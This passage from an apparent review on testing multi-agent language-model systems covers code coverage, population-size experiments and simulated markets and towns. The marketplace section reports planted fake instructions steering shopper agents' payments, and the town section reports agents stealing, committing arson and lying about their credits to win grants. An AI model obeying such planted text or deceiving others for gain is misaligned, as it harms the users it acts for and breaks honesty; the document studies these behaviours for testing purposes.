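The program's code provides a more objective denominator. An agent's harness is the ordinary software around the language model, which passes it messages, stores its memory, carries out its tool calls and coordinates it with other agents. Testers can count the lines of code in a harness and record which ones run during a test, without needing a language model to decide what to count.

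*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much code the developers' own tests ran in ten popular open-source agent systems, five of them with multiple agents. The study focused mainly on code that depends on the model's output, because that code has to handle almost any output. The tests ran an average of 44 per cent of those lines. The researchers then sampled 700 conditions, points where the harness chooses what to do next based on the model's output. The tests tried every outcome of 26 per cent of these conditions and never reached half of the 700.

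Conditions that control orchestration (how the system coordinates its agents and their steps) had the worst coverage. The tests fully covered 14 of the 98 in the sample and missed 62 entirely, whereas they fully covered 63 of 165 conditions that handle tool calls. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow an explicit format, so a developer can write a valid one and vary it. Reaching an orchestration condition may require a particular series of earlier exchanges and the state they left behind. This dependence on history also limits covering arrays.

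The researchers used mutation testing to find out whether running the code was enough to catch faults in it. They made small deliberate errors in the code and counted how many caused a test to fail. The tests caught about a third. Roughly 38 per cent of the errors were in code that no test ran, and another 26 per cent were in code that tests ran without failing. Coverage predicted fault detection only loosely in these projects. Tests in projects with higher coverage generally caught more errors, from 4 per cent in the least covered project to 71 per cent in the most covered, but three projects whose tests ran between 54 and 57 per cent of the relevant lines caught 35, 42 and 53 per cent.

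Xiong and colleagues also built a tool, HarnessTester, that writes new tests for code the existing ones miss. It gives the test-writing model guidance on how the parts of a harness exchange data, and lets it look up the relevant definitions, so that the tests use realistic messages and states. They tried it on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, telling it which functions contained each bug. Even with that information, it exposed only 43. A version without the guidance and look-up exposed 15, and the best general-purpose tools exposed two. On recent versions of the ten systems, HarnessTester found 88 previously unreported bugs, 69 of which developers have confirmed. So tests that reach neglected code can find real faults, especially if they use realistic messages and states.

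For the headphone market, harness coverage would be useful for checking individual agents before studying how they interact. It could reveal a seller that loses track of its stock after a failed tool call. But prices can climb without a bug in any harness, so a test suite could run every line of all ten harnesses without ever producing a price climb.

### High scores for random behaviour

Makers of self-driving cars have to test them against other agents whose reactions they can't script in advance. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated a car on a 99-metre stretch of road with one to five pedestrian agents. He compared six types of pedestrian and gave each group five runs of 100 tests. His coverage measures included the variety of situations that arose and the variety of actions the pedestrians took.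 He also counted "interesting" tests, in which a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

Random pedestrians, which ignored the car, had far higher action coverage than any other type and also reached many different situations. Yet they produced the fewest interesting tests. With one pedestrian on the road, 3.8 per cent of tests with random pedestrians were interesting, compared with 16 per cent for a type that had learned by trial and error. With five pedestrians, the figures were 22.8 and 40.2 per cent. Erratic movement easily produces many different actions, but no real pedestrian would do most of them, and few challenge the car.

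This result is partly due to the design. The simulation ended each test as soon as it became interesting, so pedestrians that were good at challenging the car had less time to add new situations to their total. Franco-Vivo also left out whether the car passed or failed, since he was assessing the pedestrians. His study is good evidence that random behaviour inflates coverage, but it can't show which pedestrians would find the most faults in a car.

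Researchers who test neural networks had already argued over neuron coverage, a measure with a similar weakness. Pei and colleagues proposed it in *DeepXplore* in 2017 as the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. It was an attractive counterpart to code coverage because anyone with the network could count the neurons and get an exact denominator. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues concluded in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that it largely was not meaningful. Tests they generated to increase neuron coverage tended to find fewer defects and to use inputs that were less natural.

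The analogy between neurons and lines of code was weaker than it seemed. Code coverage has at least a logical connection to finding bugs, because a test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs. But a single neuron has no separate function that a tester could check, because a network's mistakes usually arise from many neurons together. Someone could easily repeat the error with collectives, for example by counting the share of possible sender–receiver pairs that have exchanged a message. Ten agents have exactly 90 such pairs, and a few minutes of trivial conversation would cover them all.

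### A measure for open-ended collectives

A usable measure would start with a list of possibilities that the tester publishes before running anything, so that nobody can trim it afterwards. The list should describe the group as well as its members. For the headphone market, it might include how many of the four sellers run on the cheap model, how many of the six shoppers do, whether sellers can see one another's prices, and whether the market lasts a day, a week or a month. These options make 210 configurations, but 35 are enough to cover every pair of settings. At 300 runs each, those 35 would take 10,500 runs, or about a week at one a minute. If a configuration never failed in its 300 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 per cent. The report should state the number of runs behind each configuration, since one run and 300 runs give the same coverage score.

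Testers also need a list of outcomes. If tests covered all 35 configurations but prices always ended close to cost, the tester would never have seen whether the oracle recognises a price climb or whether the spending limit contains one. A better report would show how often each configuration ended in low prices, a price climb, one dominant seller or stalled bargaining. It could also record events along the way, such as three price cuts in a row that rivals matched, to capture some of the history that input settings leave out. An archive from an automated search could supply an example of each. Outcomes that fit no category should go into one for surprises, because the Good–Turing estimate depends on outcomes seen only once.

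Full coverage of outcomes would be a bad target because a good system may never produce some of them. A perfect team can't score 100 per cent on FLARE's list, and a market with a firm price cap may never have a price climb, however long the tester looks. If testers earned credit for every outcome they produced, they would also have a reason to use absurd agents, like the random pedestrians. It would help to record separately which outcomes occurred with agents that owners might deploy and which needed an agent built to cause trouble.

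Testers need to check that any coverage measure they use tracks failures. As in mutation testing, they could plant faults in the collective, for instance by telling one seller to follow every price rise or giving two agents a hidden channel. They could then compare how many of these faults are detected by test suites with high and low coverage. The suites should use the same number of runs, because a larger suite tends to cover more and find more faults even if the measure is poor. Planted faults are limited to those testers can think of, which is one reason Xiong and colleagues also used bugs from the projects' histories. A similar collection of real collective failures would make a better benchmark, but each entry would need to include enough of the original configuration for others to reproduce the failure.

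In an open environment, other people can change the denominator of even a well-tested coverage measure. Suppose a tester has covered every pair of roles with the four models on the market, and a fifth model arrives. Each pair of roles now has 25 combinations instead of 16, so coverage drops from 100 to 64 per cent. Coverage of complete configurations would drop to 11 per cent. A coverage score for such a market therefore needs a date and a list of the models it counted.

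## Experiments that vary the size and make-up of the population

A firm that plans to open the headphone market to 1,000 agents will probably test it with far fewer to save money. Whether the small test is useful depends on how the group's behaviour changes as the group grows. Several teams have studied this by changing only the number of agents, or only the mix of agents. Most of their tasks are very simple ones from physics and sociology, in which an agent chooses between two options. These tasks are poor models of bargaining, but researchers can repeat them thousands of times and compare the results with a mathematical theory.

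### The naming game

In the naming game, players try to agree on a word for something with nobody in charge. Researchers have long used it with human volunteers and simple programs to study how conventions arise. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the players. In each turn, the simulation picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what its partner chose, and it remembers its last five encounters. The prompt never mentions a wider population, so an agent has no reason to aim for a common convention, but in most populations everyone still ends up using the same word.

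The study builds on *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), in which Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that a group can have a bias that none of its members has. Some populations settle on one of two words more often than the other, even when agents with empty memories pick each word half the time. Asking each agent for its first choice would therefore not reveal the bias. The bias probably arises because agents that start neutral may not stay neutral. After a mixed record of matches and failures, an agent may be slightly more likely to stick with one word than with the other, and these small differences add up over many encounters.

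Flint and colleagues studied how this bias depends on the number of agents. They used four models (Qwen's QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1) and eleven pairs of words that tend to reveal social bias, such as "her" and "his". All agents in a population ran on the same model. For each of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, they ran 1,000 simulations of 24 agents.

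They could do so many runs because they didn't call the model for every choice. An encounter has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers at most five encounters can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word in each state, and let simulated agents draw from that table. Such a table is a response function, which gives the measured probability that an agent takes an action, given what it sees the others do. Flint and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper describes how they checked this shortcut. For Phi-4 with a memory of three encounters, only four of 64 states had stored probabilities that differed significantly from those in 1,000 direct answers, and about three would be expected by chance. Populations of agents that queried the model directly gave results similar to those that used the table, although with only 20 or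 50 runs per data point.

With 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened individual agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. The direction was hard to predict from the individual agents. Agents on all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but populations on Qwen and Phi-4 converged on "her", while those on GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

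The effect of size is clearest in GPT-4o populations that had to choose between "White" and "African". A single agent favored neither word.

| Agents in the population | Runs with a consensus that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

For every model and word pair, one word won more often as the population grew, and above a critical population size it won every time the agents reached a consensus. Two agents were enough for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White", the outcome stayed uncertain up to about 10,000 agents. Testers therefore have no general rule for how many agents are enough. The number depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding, as City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, also says in its account of the study.

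Results from a small group are often a usable guide to a large one. A tester who ran ten GPT-4o agents would see "African" win 72 per cent of the time and could correctly guess that it would also win in a larger population. The tester's only mistake would be to expect "White" to still win occasionally. But individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more, so tests with five agents would have predicted the wrong word for every larger population. Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", reached a consensus in small groups but increasingly failed to in large ones.

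Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Neutral agents still developed a collective bias that grew with the size of the population. The researchers have yet to test whether the full range of effects, including the reversals, also appears when agents exchange reasons.

### An equation for a very large population

Mean-field theory predicts a large population from the average effect of the others on each member. For the naming game, Flint and colleagues write it as one equation for each memory state k:

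dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and dxₖ/dt is how fast that share changes. The term −xₖ represents agents leaving state k. Every encounter updates an agent's memory, so more agents leave the state when more are in it. The double sum runs over every possible pair of states and represents agents arriving in state k. In a large population, xᵢ xⱼ is the chance that a randomly chosen agent is in state i and its partner in state j, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that their encounter then puts the first agent in state k.

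The values of Pₖ(i, j) come directly from the response function. Suppose an agent in state i says "her" with probability 0.9, and its partner in state j says "her" with probability 0.6. Both say it with probability 0.54. If they do, the agent forgets its oldest encounter and adds one in which both players said "her", which determines its new state. The other three outcomes have probabilities of 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04 and lead to other states.

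The equation doesn't include the number of agents. It describes a population so large that the share of agents in each state always equals its expected value, so the same starting point always leads to the same end. That is why the simulations became predictable as they grew. One lucky match can decide which word a group of three adopts, but lucky and unlucky matches cancel out among 10,000 agents.

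Flint and colleagues then asked what happens if a few agents stray from a consensus. The consensus is stable if the other agents draw them back, and unstable if they win others over. In most of the combinations, consensus on the winning word was stable, and in some of these, consensus on the other word was stable too. For the Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable, which explains why the large populations never settled on a word.

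Where both words are stable, the starting point determines which one the population adopts. All the simulated agents started with empty memories, and large populations always moved towards the same word. A population that had already used the other word for long enough would have kept using it. A test that always starts with empty memories can't reveal that outcome, however many agents it includes.

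### Groups in which every agent sees all the others

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), each agent sees what all the others support, rather than seeing one partner at a time as in the naming game. Half the agents start with the option "k" and half with "z". The researchers chose meaningless letters because the models strongly preferred words like "yes" to words like "no". At each step, one randomly chosen agent reads a list of the others' current choices and chooses again. The agents have no memory, and the prompt doesn't ask them to agree. A run ends when they are unanimous or when each has chosen about ten times.

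Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. De Marzo and colleagues found that the chance of an agent choosing the first option closely follows

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The formula fitted every model in their comparison except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models differed only in β, which the researchers call the majority force. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support "k", so that m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses "k" with a probability of about 60 per cent, which matches its current support, so on average the lead neither grows nor shrinks. If β is 2, the probability is 69 per cent and the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, it is 55 per cent and the lead fades. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up.

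A group with a β above 1 forms a majority but may never become unanimous. With a β of 2, the lead settles at about 0.96, which leaves about 2 per cent of agents in the minority at any moment. In a group of 30, there is a roughly even chance at any moment that no agent is in the minority, so the group soon reaches unanimity. In a group of 1,000, about 20 agents are in the minority on average, and the chance that none are at a given moment is less than one in a billion.

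When a group is nearly unanimous, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. That number is below one only if β is greater than ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the group's random fluctuations. The threshold rises from about 1.7 for 30 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the measured β also falls once the group is large enough. The critical population size is the size at which β drops below the threshold.

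They estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents failed to agree and split into camps, which kept splitting until they were small enough to be unanimous. The evidence for the largest groups is limited. The average time to reach agreement is based on five runs for most group sizes, but GPT-4 Turbo had only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

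These models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times. In the study, models with higher scores on a general knowledge test tended to have larger critical sizes, so current models may be able to agree in much larger groups. The figures of 30, 80 and 1,000 are therefore a poor basis for planning a test today. The method for finding them is more likely to remain useful, as is the finding that the same kind of agent can behave differently in a larger group. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, but not agents working together on complex tasks.

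### Why size helps one group agree and stops another

Adding agents makes the outcome certain in the naming game but prevents full agreement in the other experiment, because chance, which matters less in a larger group, has a different role in each. In the naming game, chance lets the weaker word win occasionally, so without it the stronger word always wins. In De Marzo and colleagues' groups, a random fluctuation briefly brings the last few dissenters into line. A large group almost never has a big enough fluctuation, so it stays just short of unanimity.

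The effect of group size also depends on how much of the group each agent sees. In the naming game, the prompt is the same length whether there are ten agents or 10,000. But an agent that sees everyone reads a list that grows with the group, and its tendency to follow the majority weakens as the list gets longer. Difficulty with counting probably doesn't explain this, because De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference across list lengths when they gave the models simple counting tasks.

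The two studies also define agreement differently. Flint and colleagues count a consensus once 98 per cent of recent encounters are matches, while De Marzo and colleagues require every agent to agree. In a group of 1,000 agents with a β of 2.5, about seven would be in the minority at any time, according to the formula. The group would fail the unanimity test but pass the 98 per cent test, because two agents picked at random would match more than 98 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent conflict between the studies is therefore due to the test oracle, but not all of it, since a group whose β falls below 1 has no lasting majority and would fail under either rule.

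Adding sellers to the headphone market could make a price climb more or less likely. If high prices last only as long as no seller undercuts the others, a climb may become less likely, because one of hundreds of sellers will probably cut its price. If each seller drifts towards the average price and tends to round up slightly, a climb could become certain. A test with four sellers might show prices climbing in a quarter of runs in either case, so the tester has to find out what the sellers respond to in order to know whether that figure will rise or fall as the market grows.

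### Predicting 1,000 agents from measurements of one

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried to predict a population's behavior from measurements of single agents. They simulated a social network of 1,000 agents, each following some of the others. A few agents start by sharing a political post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts share it, the agent receives a prompt with the number who have done so and answers yes or no to sharing it too. Sharing is permanent, so the post either dies out or spreads in a cascade.

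The response function is f(m, k), the probability that an agent, asked once, shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. In this study, m is a count of contacts, not a lead. Baumann and Starnini measured the function by asking the model the same question 200 times for each combination of m and k, up to 155 contacts. This took about two million queries for each of four posts.

Whether a language-model agent shared a post depended on how many of its contacts had shared it, even when the fraction was the same. Many older theories of how behaviour spreads assume that only the fraction matters. When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The wording of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three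 contacts had shared a post, the probability was 0.82 for a post in favour of gun ownership and at most 0.23 for the other posts.

An agent may get several requests, so the researchers had to convert f into the probability that it has shared by the end. The agent is still holding out only if it said no every time, which gives

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, if the probability were 0.1 at each of three requests, the agent would have a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, chance of sharing by the end. Baumann and Starnini put F and the share of agents with each number of contacts into a mean-field theory for networks. The theory predicts how far the post spreads and how many agents have to share it at the start for it to reach most of the network.

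The predictions closely matched full simulations on three kinds of network, with 100 runs for each post, network and starting share. They also captured the tipping points, where a slightly larger starting share turns a small cascade into one that reaches at least half the agents. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the tipping point ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent of the population, depending on the post. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

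Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that this agreement is expected. Their agents see only the post, m and k, so a table that covers all three describes them completely. In a more informative test, they left out the number of contacts by averaging the response over all the numbers of contacts that occur in a network, and used only the fraction of contacts that had shared. On the networks with very well-connected agents, the averaged response predicted that almost any start would set off a huge cascade. For the gun post on a sparse network, it failed to predict a cascade that occurred. A response measured in one large group where everyone sees everyone, as in De Marzo and colleagues' study, also gave poor predictions for a network.

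The simple average is a rather weak baseline because, on the networks with very well-connected agents, those with ten or more contacts made up 11 per cent of the population but 94 per cent of the average. Baumann and Starnini also tried a fairer average, weighted by how many agents have each number of contacts, but the predicted size of the cascade was still off by at least 2.9 per cent of the population on average for every post and network. They showed that no correction based on the network alone can remove the error, because the error's size and even its direction depend on the post.

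They conclude that a population is predictable if the tester measures each agent in the context in which it will act. Their evidence comes from one small model, mistral:7b, with one prompt and a yes-or-no choice. The formula for F requires each answer to be independent of earlier ones, which would not hold if an agent remembered declining a post yesterday. Different personas, or contacts with names and reputations, would each give the tester something more to measure.

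### How many language-model drivers cause a traffic jam

All the populations so far ran on a single model. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) varied the mix of drivers in a simulation of 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long. In some cars, the language model GLM-4-Flash chose a change of speed every half second. A standard car-following formula drove the rest, and software kept all the cars from colliding. The setup copies a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a track of the same length at about 30 kilometres an hour, and stop-and-go waves appeared without any obstacle.

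With the formula driving every car, traffic flowed steadily at 28 kilometres an hour. With the language model driving every car, waves formed and the average speed fell to about 20. In mixed traffic, the change from steady flow to waves happened over a narrow range in the share of cars driven by the model.

| Language-model drivers out of 22 | Runs | Free-flowing | Congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
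| 4 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Qi and Guan put the critical share at about 23 per cent, or five cars. The language-model drivers regularly mentioned safe distances in their written reasoning, but they sometimes made opposite choices in nearly the same situation. Ten seconds into one run, three cars in a row had similar speeds and gaps of about five metres, but two slowed slightly and the third sped up. Such differences gradually closed some of the gaps until a car braked hard and the braking spread backwards. Adding random noise to formula-driven cars produced much weaker variations in speed, so noise alone doesn't seem to explain the waves.

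The threshold is uncertain because there were few runs. All ten runs with six language-model drivers were congested, but the chance of free flow could still be as high as 26 per cent, and the chance of congestion with two such drivers could be as high as 63 per cent even though all three runs flowed freely. The threshold also depends on traffic density. With fewer than half as many cars per kilometre, no share of language-model drivers caused the waves. The comparison with the formula is a little unfair, because human drivers produced waves on a track just as crowded. The study is evidence that these drivers are less steady than an idealised formula, but it doesn't show whether they are worse than people.

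The outcome changes suddenly, which is the important point for testing. A company that tried one or two language-model cars among 22 would probably see nothing unusual, and could then have a jam in every run after adding four more. Qi and Guan had no theory to predict where the change would come. They found it by running the simulation with different numbers of language-model drivers and fitting a curve to the results.

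### When theory can stand in for a run

Flint and colleagues used a table of 1,365 memory states to work out what a population of 10,000 copies of Qwen would do, without running the copies. Baumann and Starnini needed about 10,000 combinations of m and k. Both methods work because the prompt contains so little that a researcher can list everything an agent might respond to.

A seller in the headphone market sees much more. If it remembers five days of prices from three rivals, and each price can take ten values, there are 10^15 possible histories, even without messages or stock levels. No tester can measure the seller's response to each one, so the tester has to guess which summary of the history matters, such as the average rival price and whether the last cut was matched, and measure the response to that. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding detail step by step until the predicted behaviour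 agrees with full simulations. The tester can check this agreement only at market sizes they can simulate in full, so the summary could still leave out something that matters only in larger markets.

De Marzo and colleagues' results show that agents' responses can change with the size of the group, so a response measured among 30 agents can be wrong for 1,000. At least for agents without memory, a tester can show a single agent an invented list of 1,000 choices and see what it picks, without running the other 999.

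Measuring each model separately could save even more runs for mixed groups, since ten agents can be divided among four models in 286 ways. Suppose De Marzo and colleagues' formula also holds in mixed groups, and that some agents have a β of 3 and the rest 0.5. A lasting majority then forms when the average β is above 1, which happens once more than a fifth of the agents have a β of 3. Researchers could calculate that share without running each mix. But the calculation assumes that an agent responds only to what the others choose, whichever model they run on. That assumption is reasonable when agents exchange single letters, but much less so when they bargain in free text, where an agent may respond to another's style or arguments.

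Theory is least reliable near a tipping point, where a small error in the measured response can change the predicted outcome completely. Even after 200 refusals in a row, the chance that an agent shares a post could still be 1.5 per cent. In Baumann and Starnini's sparse network, the gun post needed to start with only about 1.6 per cent of agents to reach most of the population. A tester who can run only a limited number of full simulations should therefore run most of them at the sizes and mixes where the theory predicts a sudden change, and a few far from any predicted change in case the theory has missed one.

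## Experiments in simulated markets and societies

Agents in a simulated market or town can haggle, steal or refuse to pay, unlike agents that only choose between two words, but each run takes much longer. Flint and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations for each combination of model and word pair, while teams that simulate whole markets and towns tend to report ten or fewer runs per configuration.

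### Shops that answer first

In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents order Mexican food or hire contractors for customers. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. Businesses send the customer's agent proposals, and it pays for one of them. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, used a small market with 33 customers and 99 businesses and a larger one with 100 customers and 300 businesses. They compared nine models and ran each experiment five times.

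A customer's score from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is what the customer's need is worth, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40. An agent that pays $18 for a complete match scores $22, and one that pays $15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating scores −$15. When the search function always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total score the market allowed. Scores were lower when agents had to write their own search queries.

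The most striking result was that agents chose the first proposal to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The bias appeared in every model, so it is probably real, but its size is less certain. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of only 4.5. Those percentages would fit nine and two purchases out of 15, and in a sample that small, one more purchase from the slowest business would cut the ratio to 3 or less.

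To show that agents put speed ahead of quality, a test also needs a late proposal that is better than the early ones. In a related test of whether agents favour the top search result, the three businesses were identical. If the three proposals in this test were equally good too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. A tester could make the last offer the cheapest, or have the marketplace hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together. In the headphone market, a strong bias towards the first offer would reward the seller with the fastest server and give it less reason to cut its price.

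The researchers also report that performance falls sharply with scale, but they varied the number of search results an agent sees, not the number of agents in the market. When they raised the number of results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the customers' total score fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. These results are useful for designing a search page, but they don't help a tester predict what happens when a market grows from 300 businesses to 3,000.

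In another experiment, some businesses' descriptions included invented awards and reviews, false warnings about rivals, or fake instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to them, and often made all their payments to businesses that used the fake instructions. How well the market resists fraud therefore depends heavily on which model the shoppers use.

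All the customers and businesses are synthetic. A program generated each customer's request and then created about three businesses to match it by taking the desired items, adding unrelated ones and drawing prices at random. The restaurants have no track record or regular customers, and the researchers acknowledge that the agents don't learn from earlier trades. A price climb like the one in the headphone market could not develop there, because it depends on sellers watching one another for days.

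### A labour market with ten runs of each condition

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a testbed in which agents hire one another. It has 25 agents, five on each of five models, and the five on each model have different skills, such as coding or data science. Every agent receives tasks from its owner and has to hire another agent to do them. The other agents submit sealed bids. The winner does the work and is guaranteed half its price, and the employer inspects the result before deciding how much of the other half to pay. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. A run lasts 24 rounds, and Liu and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

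The work is real in the sense that the 234 tasks come from existing benchmarks, so the researchers can score the results. The employer doesn't see the score. For a finished contract, the employer's owner pays it

Reward = B × m × c / s

In this formula, c is the computing cost of a reference model's attempt at the task, s is the task's success rate, m is a markup of 5, and B is the number of similar tasks in the contract. For ten tasks that each cost 10 cents to attempt and have a 50% success rate, the reward is $10. Liu and colleagues put ten tasks in each contract because the reward for a single task didn't cover the cost of the agents' deliberation about whom to hire and what to bid.

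A single task can take 15 minutes, so the testbed stores the result and reuses it when the same kind of agent gets the same task. Bidding, hiring and paying still use fresh calls to the models. Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut changed the results much less than ordinary variation between runs. Other testbeds could use the same method to run more repeats, as long as they study how agents deal with one another and not the work itself.

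When agents could trade, they produced 1.58 times as much surplus (the value of the work minus its computing cost) per completed task as when each agent did its own tasks. Some gain is to be expected when employers can choose a specialist, and the figure leaves out tasks that nobody completed. Employers underpaid for 14 per cent of adequate work. When work was poor but not worthless, the payment had little to do with its quality.

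The largest change came from telling agents which model their trading partners ran on. Trade between agents on different models then dropped sharply, with no clear gain in quality or wealth. Because the same mix of models can behave differently when agents have this information, a tester would have to try each mix twice, once with the models hidden and once with them visible.

Every run started with five agents on each of five models, which is only one of the 23,751 ways to divide 25 agents among five models. The mix then changed during the run as the market removed poor agents. In a harsher version, the market removed three agents every three rounds, and both quality and wealth fell. Ten runs are enough to detect effects this large, but not to rule out an occasional disaster.

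### Ten agents in a town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which, according to Verdict, builds autonomous agents and orchestration systems for businesses. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how people think about agent safety, and it uses the results to argue for formally verified safeguards. It has also released its prompts and logs, so outsiders can check its account.

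The town has more than 40 locations, and the agents have over 120 tools for moving, talking, voting, publishing, trading, punching, stealing and committing arson. Each agent has a role, such as risk researcher or resource strategist. Its energy drains constantly, and it needs credits to recharge. Agents earn credits mainly by pitching their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. An agent dies if its energy runs out or if the others vote to remove it.

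Four of the five worlds each ran on a single model. The fifth had three agents on Google's Gemini, three on xAI's Grok, two on Claude and two on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Emergence AI's own page, *Emergence World*, gives these totals, in which a crime is a successful punch, theft or arson.

| World | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
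| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

No agents died in the Gemini world, even though it had by far the most crime. The GPT-5-mini agents broke hardly any rules, but they neglected to keep themselves supplied with energy and all died.

The total of 352 offences for the mixed world is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also gives one agent's arsons as 28 in one place and 56 in another. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in this world levelled off because the behaviour had run its course or because the agents developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, given on the company's page, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

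The instructions probably raised the crime figures. Agents need "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to get it, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The role description for the conflict mediator recommends physical confrontations. All the models received the same mixed instructions, so the differences between them are still informative. But the totals are specific to this prompt, and one that didn't suggest violence might have produced far less of it.

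Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" but don't give a number. For each world, their figures come from one run that they consider representative, and they found the same overall pattern in the other runs.

### Five mixes out of 286

The five worlds cover five of the 286 ways to divide ten agents among four models. In four of the five, every agent runs on the same model. In Qi and Guan's traffic simulation, only a few extra cars turned free flow into congestion. A similar tipping point somewhere between two and ten Claude agents would not show up in these worlds.

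The agents also have different roles, so it matters which model fills each role. There are 25,200 ways to assign the models in the mixed world to its ten roles, and the study tried one. Among the three Gemini agents, the resource strategist broke the rules in 7.8 per cent of its actions, the behaviour analyst in 3.1 per cent and the conflict mediator in 0.6 per cent.

This complicates one of the paper's main findings. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own world but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. That may be right, but Grok filled only three roles in the mixed world. Much of the early violence in the Grok world involved the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, which both ran on Gemini in the mixed world. The Grok world also ended after about four days, so its rate describes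 only the beginning of a run. Rotating the models through the roles would separate these explanations, but it would require many more runs.

### The Claude agents' crimes

The result that drew most attention is that Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but committed some when mixed with agents running on other models. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The two Claude agents in the mixed group took 8,168 actions between them, and the paper's breakdown shows that only one of them, a risk researcher called Kade, committed any offences. On the tenth day, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned Kade's home and the town library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole its credits twice. The threat doesn't count as a crime under the definition used for the totals.

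Kade may have picked up the habits of its neighbours. Or agents on this model may retaliate against arsonists wherever they live, but had no arsonists to retaliate against in the Claude world. A tester could find out by placing one scripted arsonist among nine Claude agents. If they retaliated, Kade's behaviour could be explained without contact with other models' norms. Either way, testing the model only among copies of itself would have missed the behaviour, and so would a week-long mixed run.

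Although the Claude world had no recorded crimes, it had the most confirmed lies of any world. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the records showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues had a language model read every logged action and flag suspected deceptions, which they then checked against the records of credits and votes. The check was essential, because in the mixed world they could confirm only 12 of 28 suspected deceptions. Seven were false alarms, including some truthful complaints about real crimes. They also note that the 29 flags in the Claude world, 11 of them from declared experiments in deception, came from only about six episodes, because an agent that tells the same lie to five others produces five flags.

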